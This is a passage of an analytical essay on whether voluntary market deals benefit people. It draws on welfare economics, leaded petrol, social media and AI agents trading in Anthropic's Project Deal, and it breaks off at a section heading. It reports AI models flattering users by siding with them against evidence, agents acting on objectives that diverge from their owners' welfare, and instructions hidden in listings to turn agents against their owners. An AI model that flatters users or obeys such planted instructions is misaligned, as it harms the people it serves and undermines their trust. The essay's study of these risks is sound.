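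In *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Shiller imagine that each shopper has a monkey on their shoulder that picks some of the purchases. A free market could then satisfy the monkeys' tastes with perfect efficiency and still leave the shoppers fatter and poorer than they want to be. Much of the book's evidence is stories about particular industries, so it doesn't establish how large the losses are. Competition also supplies products that help people stick to their goals, such as salads, gym classes and apps that block other apps. But the argument undercuts the hope that competition alone will remove bad deals, because sellers can profit from a bad deal as long as people keep accepting it.

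Choices alone can't show why people made them. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices people make while addicted, or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions distort a choice and how much information is enough, and that the record of choices doesn't answer either question.

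### Whether anyone else could judge better

John Stuart Mill gave the standard liberal reply in *On Liberty* (1859). People make mistakes about their own good, he argued, but they know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do and care more about the result. Society will therefore usually do worse when it overrules them.

This argument is about who should decide, and it can hold even if premise 2 is false. If a patient would pick the right treatment 60% of the time and an official only 50% of the time, the patient should choose, but will still be wrong 40% of the time. The argument is also stronger in some cases than in others. Mill was surely right that a distant official can't tell whether Erin would be happier in a house. In the insurance case, though, anyone with a calculator and an hour could have chosen better than most of the employees did.

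Capable AI weakens the first of Mill's two reasons. An assistant that had read years of Erin's messages might predict better than she could whether she would regret the quarry job. The second reason still holds, because the company that runs the assistant may care about her only as a source of revenue. Knowledge of her weak points is as useful for exploiting her as for helping her, so an outsider who knows more about her can be more dangerous than one who knows less.

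A reader commenting on the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future* used this as an objection to the whole proposal. Humans make systematic mistakes by the standards of common sense, so their trades with a superintelligent AI needn't benefit them, even if they consent to each one. To prevent this, someone would have to know which trades are good for people, which would mean working out what common sense implies and improving on it where it is inconsistent or wrong. Anyone who could do that would have solved key parts of the alignment problem, and voluntary cooperation was supposed to make solving it unnecessary.

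The word "systematic" is essential to the objection. Suppose there are ten deals Erin might be offered. Five would gain her 2 points each and five would lose her 1 point each, but all ten look to her like a gain of 1.

| What the other party offers | Deals Erin accepts | Her real gain |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, not knowing which are which | 10 | 5 |
| Only the five that hurt her | 5 | −5 |

A trading partner that knows no more than Erin will offer her a mix of good and bad deals, and she comes out ahead despite her mistakes. A partner that can predict her mistakes, and profits more from the bad deals, can offer her only those. Her judgement is equally poor in both rows. Small losses also add up. Someone who loses 1% of their wealth on each of 300 trades ends up with about 5% of it, even though no single trade looked alarming.

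Still, people can protect themselves without knowing as much as the objection implies. Laws against fraud and rules that let buyers cancel a purchase within two weeks block many bad deals, and lawmakers wrote them without a complete theory of human values. But these rules target familiar tricks, and a much more capable seller could look for new ones. It seems that partial knowledge of what is good for people gives them partial protection, and that this protection weakens as the gap in ability between buyers and sellers widens.

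Erin could defend herself with her own AI adviser, as capable as the seller's. That would help if people picked advisers for the quality of their advice.

### Advisers that flatter

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what people think of AI advice that takes their side. They first measured how often 11 models in use at the time sided with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. For every post, the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer had not behaved badly in 51% of cases.

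The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which other readers had sided against the main character, and imagined being that character. Each participant saw an AI reply that either endorsed the character's behaviour or agreed with the critics. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

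| Effect of flattering AI, compared with non-flattering AI | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

In both experiments, people who got the flattering answers also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but they remained after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. One possible reason is that the flattering AI mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found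 that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that participants preferred flattering chatbots even when the advice was bad. The two experiments in the preprint support a slightly weaker claim. Each participant saw only one kind of AI, so nobody chose a flattering adviser over a candid one. The researchers also measured what people intended to do straight afterwards, not how their relationships fared later. In the second experiment they had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But if repairing relationships is usually good for people, participants gave higher ratings to the answers that served them worse.

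Developers train models partly on users' ratings. Cheng and colleagues warn that this training can amplify flattery, and that companies have little reason to stop it while it keeps users coming back. This is Akerlof and Shiller's mechanism, and it doesn't require anyone to intend it, because a company that simply gave users more of what they rated highly would end up selling them flattery.

### When a machine chooses for its owner

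A delegate, unlike an adviser, makes the final decision for Erin. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how delegation affects the first welfare theorem, the classical result that competitive markets reach Pareto efficient outcomes under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that the one who chooses is also the one whose welfare is at stake. Perrier drops that assumption and asks what has to replace it.

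In Perrier's model, W is the principal's welfare from an outcome, U is the score the delegate's own objective gives that outcome, and the divergence D is U minus W. Suppose Erin (the principal) asks an AI agent (the delegate) to book her a holiday. The agent learned her tastes from patchy feedback, and three bookings fit her budget.

| Booking | Erin's welfare (W) | Agent's score (U) | Divergence (D) |
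|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Hotel | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Resort | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The agent books the hotel because 9 is its highest score, and Erin gets 7 when she could have had 10. Nobody cheated her, and the hotel charged the market price.

Perrier proves a limit on how large such a loss can be. Since W equals U minus D, Erin's loss from getting the hotel is

W(cottage) − W(hotel) = [U(cottage) − U(hotel)] + [D(hotel) − D(cottage)].

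The first bracket can't be positive, because the agent would then have booked the cottage. So the loss is at most D(hotel) − D(cottage), which is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the actual loss of 3 is within that limit. A cruder limit is twice the largest divergence among the options, or 6. The finer limit also shows that Erin loses only when the agent overrates some options relative to others. If the agent scored every booking 5 points too high, D would be the same for all of them, and it would choose the cottage.

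The restated theorem still holds when there is a divergence, provided something corrects for it. For example, a charge of 2 on hotel bookings would cut the agent's score for the hotel to 7, so the agent would book the cottage. Perrier suggests that legal liability, audits or disclosure of how developers trained the agent could provide the correction. If Erin's agent passes the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the correction has to cover the sum of the divergences each agent adds. Without a correction, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome.

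Setting the right charge requires knowing W, and if anyone had a reliable measure of W, the developers could have trained the agent on it. Perrier also notes that the size of a divergence is meaningful only if U and W share a common scale, which *Gaming the Future* set out to avoid. Without a common scale, we can say that Erin would have preferred the cottage, but not how much she lost or how big the charge should be.

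The divergence can also shrink without the agent improving. If the hotel's advertising persuaded Erin to adore hotels, her ranking would come to match the agent's. Perrier's theorem rules this out with a separate condition, that nobody may manipulate another's beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. Perrier reasons that satisfying a preference someone else induced is worth less to a person than satisfying one they formed themselves. Perrier's example is an AI company that sells a service cheaply while using technology that steers its customers' attention and wants. The low price leaves out part of what the customers give up.

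### Paying sellers for the good they do

Edelman and colleagues propose that an AI-enabled intermediary negotiate on behalf of thousands of customers and pay each supplier according to how much it had measurably improved their lives, judged by their own values. A gym, for example, would earn money for keeping its members energetic rather than from memberships they forgot to cancel. The company behind an AI assistant would earn more if its users' lives went better. A large intermediary could also bargain with big suppliers on more equal terms than a lone customer can, and could investigate results that no customer has time to check.

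Clicks aren't a reliable guide to what people value, so Edelman and colleagues favour methods that look for the considerations behind a choice. In one existing method, a chatbot interviews people. Asked how an AI should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, people who began with a slogan or a verse of scripture moved, on reflection, to considerations such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more experience of life. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people will accept such a method, but it doesn't show that the method can measure whether a gym or a chatbot has improved anyone's life, which the payments would depend on.

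Suppliers would have strong reasons to game the measure. Suppose a gym earns 10 for each point a member's vitality rises. Carol would gain 3 points this year without any help, while Dave would gain 2, but only with coaching that costs the gym 15. The gym makes 30 by signing Carol up and ignoring her, and 5 by helping Dave, so it will advertise to people like Carol. The intermediary could fix this by comparing members with similar people who didn't join and paying only for the difference, in which case the gym would earn nothing from Carol.

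A comparison group doesn't help if the supplier can influence the answers. Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two kinds of AI at random, and those who got the flattering one still rated its answers 9% higher. An intermediary that paid by ratings would have rewarded the flattering AI. It could pay for repaired friendships instead, but that would reward assistants for urging everyone to apologize, including people who would do better to leave a cruel friend. A patient supplier might even try to change customers' values, by encouraging them to want things that are cheap to provide or to expect less from life, as Sen's widows did.

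The questions that Edelman and colleagues leave open include how to resist manipulation and who should bear the risk when a benefit takes years to appear. The intermediary would also be a delegate, and its objective could diverge from its customers' welfare. If joining one were voluntary, people would choose among intermediaries much as they choose among chatbots, and an intermediary might sign up the most customers by telling them their lives were going very well.

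## Profit-seeking firms and costs borne by others

Suppose Erin takes the quarry job freely and it does her good, and the builders who buy the stone are glad to have it. Premises 1 and 2 hold for everyone who makes a deal. But each load of stone also raises dust, which settles on villagers who didn't agree to it. Economists call this cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal and the price doesn't include it. Premise 3, that deals do not harm outsiders, is therefore false in this case.

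Externalities that are small for each person can add up to a large loss. Suppose one sale of stone is worth 100 to the buyer and seller together, and its dust costs each of 1,000 other villagers 0.15, perhaps in extra laundry. Nobody would go to court over 0.15, but the villagers together lose 150, which is 50 more than the buyer and seller gain.

In a village of 1,002 people, 501 pairs could each make one such sale and split the gain. Each person would gain 50 from their own sale and lose 0.15 on each of the other 500, or 75 in all. Everyone would end up 25 worse off, even though every sale was voluntary and benefited both the buyer and the seller. A villager who didn't trade would do even worse, losing the full 75.

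### What the first welfare theorem proves

The most rigorous argument for leaving people to trade is the first welfare theorem, which shows that trade at market prices leads to a Pareto efficient result if certain conditions hold. Perrier extended the theorem to AI delegates using the same proof by contradiction.

Write p for the list of prices, xᵢ for the bundle of goods that person i ends up with, and p·xᵢ for what that bundle costs. Suppose the economy could have produced some other set of bundles, x′ᵢ, that at least one person prefers and nobody likes less. Anyone who prefers their new bundle could not have afforded it, or they would have bought it, so for them p·x′ᵢ > p·xᵢ. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, they could have bought it and spent the change on something they wanted, which would have left them better off than the bundle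 they chose. Adding up over everyone gives

Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ.

But firms have already made as much profit as they can at these prices, so the economy can't produce goods worth more than those it already produces. The supposed improvement is therefore impossible. For example, if Alice's shopping cost 20 and Bob's cost 12, the economy's output is worth 32. An arrangement that Alice prefers and Bob likes as much as his current one would cost more than 20 for her and at least 12 for him. The total would be more than 32, which exceeds what the economy can produce.

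The proof breaks down if any of four main conditions fails.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete markets | The cost of a bundle has to cover everything people care about | No shop sells clean air |
| Price-taking | Buyers and sellers have to treat prices as fixed | A lone seller holds back supply to raise the price |
| No externalities | How well a bundle suits someone can't depend on what others buy | Quarry dust |
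| Adequate information | People have to know what they are buying | A seller hides a defect |

AI could make some of these failures more common. Pricing agents that learned to keep prices high together would violate the second condition. Perrier describes a threat to the fourth. If AI systems can cheaply produce convincing certificates of authenticity, buyers can't tell genuine goods from fraudulent ones, so both will sell at the same price. When a condition fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect it.

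Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the market is efficient, not that people live well. Its no-externalities condition doesn't rule out losses that reach people only through prices, such as when a shop loses a customer to the shop next door. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine two apple growers in a perfectly competitive market, one growing red apples and the other blue. The market is efficient both before and after red apples go out of fashion, but the red-apple grower, who has no savings, loses her only income and starves, while her rival prospers.

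It is wasteful to keep growing apples that nobody wants, which is a good reason for the red-apple grower to stop but doesn't justify letting her starve. According to the second welfare theorem in economics, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes people's assets in the right way. The government could therefore give her enough to live on and then leave the market alone, but it would have to take the money from someone, quite possibly her rival, without asking. Anyone who defends markets this way accepts that voluntary dealing needs help from compulsion.

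### Bargaining over the damage

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can sometimes deal with an externality by making another bargain. Suppose a quarry's sale is worth 100 to the buyer and seller together, but the dust costs a single neighbour 150. If the quarry has a right to make dust, the neighbour can offer them 125 to cancel the sale. The buyer and seller then share 125 instead of 100, and the neighbour loses 125 instead of 150. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the quarry would have to pay at least 150 for permission to make a sale worth 100, so it won't make the sale. The sale doesn't happen in either case, and the law determines only whether the neighbour has to pay to prevent it.

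This stops working when the same 150 is spread over 1,000 villagers. Buying off the quarry for 125 would take 0.125 from each. A villager who keeps her share leaves the fund at 124.875, which the buyer and seller would still accept, so she can have clean air for nothing. If her neighbours reason the same way, there is no fund. Cancelling the sale also saves only 50 overall, or 0.05 per villager, so the fund isn't worth organising if contacting each villager and agreeing on a share costs more than that.

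Giving the villagers a right to clean air would prevent this sale, but it could also block sales that would benefit everyone involved. Suppose another sale is worth 200 and raises the same amount of dust. The quarry could pay each villager 0.15 and still leave 50 for the buyer and seller, so all 1,002 people could gain. But it would need 1,000 signatures, and any villager could refuse to sign unless given a large part of that 50. If every outsider had a veto, two people could hardly trade at all without first finding everyone else the trade affected.

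Coase thought government regulation could improve matters when an externality affects many people, as smoke usually does, but he warned that regulation has its own costs and sometimes does more harm than good. A tax of 150 on each sale would stop the first sale and allow the second without any bargaining. But someone would have to measure the damage and collect the tax whether or not the quarry agreed. Measuring damage by what people would pay to avoid it also favours the rich, since a poor villager can pay little for clean air however badly the dust affects her lungs.

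### Profit within the rules

Many of the largest externalities come from companies. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) is the best-known defence of managers who pursue profit. The economist Milton Friedman argued in it that an executive works for the company's owners and should do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who cuts pollution beyond what the law requires, at the owners' expense, is spending other people's money on a public purpose. He compared this to levying a tax, which he considered a job for elected governments. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since being good at running a company doesn't make someone an expert on problems such as inflation.

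Friedman's ideal market is close to the one in *Gaming the Future*. In both, all cooperation is voluntary, and everyone involved benefits or can stay out. Friedman called this principle unanimity and contrasted it with politics, where people who lose a vote have to conform. He conceded that unanimity isn't always feasible, and he left pollution largely to government. His defence of profit therefore depends on how good the rules are. A quarry owner who cares only about money will make both sales if there is no tax, but with a tax of 150 per sale he will make the same choices as an owner who cares about the villagers.

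Friedman's essay also gives executives little reason not to try to change the rules. He thought that companies harmed a free society when they presented self-interested spending as public-spirited, but he said it would be inconsistent of him to ask them to stop, because that would be asking for social responsibility. By the same reasoning, he could hardly ask them to stop lobbying against a pollution law if the lobbying was honest and profitable.

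The philosopher Joseph Heath fills this gap without giving up on profit. Endörfer and Larue explain that Heath thinks profit-seeking is justified because competitive markets produce efficient outcomes, so it is not justified where the theorem's conditions fail. They sum up his advice to managers as "Do not exploit market failures." A manager may drive a rival out of business with a better product, but may not hide a defect, or release dust just because no law forbids it. A review of Heath's book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists seven duties that follow, including minimising negative externalities and not opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections.

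Endörfer and Larue doubt that managers could follow this advice, because real markets never meet all the conditions for a perfect market and nobody knows which bargains a perfect market would have produced. But requiring only that deals benefit both sides sets the standard too low. They suggest that managers should at least avoid exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm, which seems workable for quarry dust. Enforcing this is harder. If controlling the dust adds 10 to the price of each load and a rival quarry doesn't control its own, the conscientious quarry will lose customers to the rival, and the village will be about as dusty as before.

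Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that this means maximising the share price. Many shareholders are ordinary people who pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Friedman would tell them to take their profits and give the money to a good cause. Hart and Zingales agree with him about corporate donations to charity, because shareholders could donate just as well themselves. But when the same process generates both the profit and the damage, undoing the damage may cost shareholders more than the company earned by causing it.

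In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or earn $150 and cause $60 of damage to other people. The extra $50 of profit wouldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a shareholder counts each dollar that strangers lose as λ dollars of her own. She will vote for the clean process if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6. That is a lot to expect, since she has to care about strangers' money nearly as much as her own. The requirement is easier to meet when the damage is large compared with the profit. If the damage were $500, any λ above 1/10 would be enough.

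Even if most shareholders care enough, the company may still end up using the dirty process. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company, which is worth $100, and announces that anyone who hasn't sold when he takes control will get only $110. Each small shareholder does better by selling, whatever the others do, and knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome. So they all sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty process, which raises the company's value to $150 and earns him $30. Nobody has a financial motive to buy a dirty company and make it clean, because they would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100.

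Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They note that American law now makes such takeovers much harder, but they think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. They propose letting shareholders vote on company policy, since a voter has reason to act as if her vote will be decisive. In *The New Corporate Governance*, they report a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for policies that may lower a company's value. Several AI companies have adopted unusual ownership structures to resist the pressure for profit. But shareholder votes would leave the villagers dependent on the shareholders' kindness, because people who breathe the dust can't vote unless they own shares.

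### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Friedman assumed that governments would set the rules and companies would compete within them. The history of leaded petrol shows how hard an industry may work to prevent such rules. In the early 1920s, General Motors and its subsidiaries began promoting a lead compound as a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking, which benefited both drivers and sellers. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

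By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds while working at the Environmental Protection Agency. In their account, the oil and lead industries had blocked such limits for 50 years. When workers who made the lead additive died of lead poisoning, the industry blamed them for careless work. It also funded most of the research on lead and health, and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. Until the early 1970s, the vast majority of relevant studies favoured the industry.

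The industry resisted again when the EPA proposed a limit in 1972. Its representatives told the agency's head that lead was an essential mineral for growth. A lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Witnesses at public hearings said the rule might close as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973. A panel of judges struck it down in January 1975, and the full appeals court restored it in March 1976.

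According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a survey between 1976 and 1980 found that nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That is almost three times the level at which American health officials now intervene. By 1999–2002, that share had fallen by 98%. Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the fall to the removal of lead from petrol, though reductions of lead in food and paint also helped.

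*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* estimates that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead exposure as small children, and that the total loss was about 824 million IQ points as of 2015. KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022) gives the average as 2.6 points per person. These figures are estimates because nobody can observe how a person would have scored without the lead. Like the villagers' 0.15, this average loss is too small to notice in any one child, but it adds up to a very large loss across the population.

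Coase's kind of bargain was never possible here. The people with most to lose were millions of small children, and most of their parents didn't know there was anything to bargain about, partly because the industry had so much control over the research. The theorem's conditions on externalities and information therefore both failed, and the companies that profited from the externality had a motive to keep people badly informed about it.

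*Moving Beyond Market Failure*, a reply to Heath, argues that when companies harm society by pursuing gains through government, the government has failed rather than the market. Bridbord and Hanson's account partly supports this, since the federal departments of health, transportation and commerce all opposed their rule. But blaming the government doesn't make premise 3 true. Petrol sales harmed outsiders whichever institution we blame for letting them continue, and the sellers had the money and the motive to keep the government from acting.

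The pattern also appeared in New Zealand. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how oil companies there were the main owners of the country's only refinery and major shareholders in Associated Octel, which sold the refinery its lead additives. The oil companies stayed out of the public argument while Octel cultivated officials in the energy ministry. Lead is an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often companies succeed in delaying rules they dislike. Bridbord and Hanson were also describing their own victory, although the blood measurements don't depend on their account.

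### A product its users would pay to be without

Social media may be a product that its own customers wish didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might later make them a real offer at a random price and hold them to their answers.

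The researchers then asked students how much they would need to be paid to quit if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to quit for money. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants, including themselves, to quit together.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
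| Only I quit | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| I quit, and others have been asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| We all quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Economists usually measure a product's benefit by the first row, which shows that users value TikTok at $55 a month compared with being left out while everyone else uses it. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, the average user is at −$24. Since that user wants $55 to leave alone, leaving alone would put them at about −$79. They are better off using TikTok while everyone else does, but would be better off still if nobody did. The students are in the same position as the stone traders, who lose 25 by trading and would lose 75 by abstaining.

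About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would have paid too, as would 56% of those who didn't use Instagram. Users who wanted the apps gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. General dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the results, because only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

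The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students are unusually heavy users. The average for Instagram is fairly close to zero. While 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Perhaps many of them wanted only a month off. Still, if even a third of a product's users would prefer a world without it, its popularity is poor evidence that it benefits them.

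Bursztyn and colleagues show that fully rational people can fall into such a trap, so these students may not have made any mistake, and better advice for individual users wouldn't get them out. Companies may also have an incentive to deepen the trap, since they can attract customers by making life worse for people who don't buy. One of the researchers' examples is the green bubble in which an iPhone displays messages from Android phones, so that everyone can see who doesn't own an iPhone. Burning down Erin's garden to make her take the job is a much more harmful version of the same tactic.

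### Corporations as a precedent for AI

Some writers think that companies like these already show what misaligned AI would be like. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that when technology executives imagine a machine pursuing its goal regardless of the consequences, they are describing how their own companies behave. The comparison seems partly right, because a large company can do far more than any one person, and it pursues profit, which only roughly matches what people want. The lead industry also resisted correction for decades. Amoral drift is another similarity, because it can lead a company to do something that most of its owners would have voted against.

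Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept much of the comparison but draw a hopeful lesson from it. They suggest that James Madison, who helped design the US Constitution, in effect saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified of their values. In their view, civilisation has worked on this alignment problem for thousands of years and already keeps institutions aligned with people by having the institutions check one another. They want to extend this arrangement to AI systems.

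The history of leaded petrol gives this answer some support. Congress passed a clean air law in 1970, and the new EPA used it to regulate lead in petrol. When the agency was slow to decide, an environmental group won a court order giving it 30 days to do so. Scientists without industry funding supplied evidence, and the appeals court upheld the agency's rule. These institutions acted without a single benevolent ruler, and several had to overcome opposition from others.

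But these checks took half a century to work, and competition between companies wasn't one of them. A petrol company can win customers by charging less, but it gains nothing by protecting children whose parents can't tell which company's lead their children are breathing. Competition can therefore keep prices down while every company pollutes. A balance of power protects outsiders only if some of the powerful institutions have a reason to take the outsiders' side and information that doesn't come from the companies they are checking.

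AI systems might be harder to check than companies. A company depends on employees, who can leak documents or refuse orders, and it can't copy its best lobbyist. If AI systems caused harm over months rather than decades, a correction that took 50 years would come too late. In other ways AI systems might be easier to check. Engineers can test them in thousands of invented situations and retrain them, which nobody can do with an oil company, and regulators could use AI to notice harms like lead poisoning much sooner. The history of corporations seems to show that people can bring a powerful system under control after it has done great damage, which is less reassuring if the damage might be irreversible.

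### Markets and the fall in poverty

The strongest evidence for markets is the fall in extreme poverty since the 1980s. About 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, compared with roughly 800 million, or about a tenth of humanity, in 2025. These figures use the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty, which it raised in 2025 to $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries.

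Most of the fall took place in China. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre estimated in 2022 that nearly 800 million people there had escaped extreme poverty in about 40 years, using an older threshold of $1.90 a day. The reforms began on farms, where from the late 1970s the government let households work their own plots instead of farming collectively, and keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. The economist Justin Yifu Lin attributed about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change. This is better evidence for voluntary dealing than the long-run trends in *Gaming the Future*, because the same people on much the same land produced far more within a few years of gaining more freedom to decide how to use it.

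People disagree about how much credit the state deserves. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that China's earlier public spending on schools and basic health care had prepared people to benefit from markets. The government also divided farmland fairly evenly between households, so nearly everyone in the countryside had land to farm when trade opened up. Russia freed its markets faster in the 1990s, under a much weaker state. Its output fell by roughly 40%, and men's life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Economists still disagree about the causes, but freer markets were clearly not enough to make people better off.

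Dylan Sullivan, Michail Moatsos and Jason Hickel challenge the Chinese figures. They count people as extremely poor if they can't afford a basic basket of food, shelter and other necessities at local prices. By this measure, an average of only 5.6% of Chinese people were extremely poor between 1981 and 1990, because the state kept necessities cheap. The rate rose to 68% in the mid-1990s, as market reforms pushed up prices, before falling again. By contrast, the World Bank's $1.90 threshold gives a rate of about 88% for 1981. Much of the disagreement is about how to value the cheap food and housing that the state provided. Using low official prices can overstate what people could buy if rations were small, but converting into dollars can understate what those rations were worth to someone with almost no cash.

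Despite these disputes, it is hard to believe that most poor people in China would be better off today without the reforms. That supports the looser reading of premise 3, that over a lifetime people gain more from the effects of other people's deals than they lose. But poverty statistics measure what people can consume and leave out most of the harm from air pollution. The Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 850,000 deaths in China in 2017 to fine particles in outdoor air. Many of the people who died had probably shared in the country's growth, but they could not choose the higher income without the pollution.

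## How AI agents behave as buyers and sellers

In the examples of Chinese farming and the petrol trade, people made the deals. Since 2025, researchers have also run markets in which AI agents buy and sell for people or companies, often without anyone approving the deals. These experiments test whether the deals benefit those the agents represent (premise 2) and leave outsiders unharmed (premise 3). They also complicate premise 1, because the agent is now the one that can refuse each deal.

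### What a weaker agent costs its owner

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic set up a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. Afterwards, the employees met to hand over the goods.

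Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model at the time. Only one run, in which every agent used Opus, was real, and the employees didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Forty-six percent of the employees said they would pay for such a service.

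By comparing what happened to the same people and the same items across runs, Anthropic estimated how much the stronger model helped.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

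These gaps are not trivial given the median price of $12. Someone who made ten purchases and ten sales through Haiku would end up about $51 worse off than if Opus had made the same trades. In one case, Opus sold a broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. Although they saw the results of all four runs before answering the survey, they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Perhaps people cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars. But Bob can hold out for a better split of the tokens only if he knows that Alice is keeping nine of them, and someone with a weak agent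 may never find out that they got a worse deal.

A bad price doesn't by itself refute premise 2, since a Haiku user who overpaid by $2.45 may still have preferred the deal to no deal. An agent failed more clearly when it bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had matched his taste very well but had no information about what he already owned, so in Perrier's terms, its score for the snowboard diverged from his welfare.

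These results come from volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and traded with colleagues using its money. Only 52 of the 69 volunteers finished the survey. Nobody was trying very hard to exploit anyone, but Anthropic warns that companies might learn to design listings that catch agents' attention, or hide instructions in them that make agents act against their owners.

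Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over cars, electronics and houses in an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game*. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its owner's budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. Stronger models again got better deals, but the choice of model mattered much more for sellers. When the opponent was GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points.

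In Project Deal, a better agent helped buyers and sellers about equally. This may differ from Zhu and colleagues' result because their sellers knew the wholesale cost and their buyers didn't, whereas the coworkers selling each other used goods in Project Deal were on a more equal footing. If so, a better agent may help shoppers least when they are dealing with a business that knows its own costs.

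Some agents in Zhu and colleagues' study also made basic mistakes. Buyers went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. The models are old by now, so newer ones may make these errors less often. More subtly, buyers that were told they had large budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price.

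### Trading work

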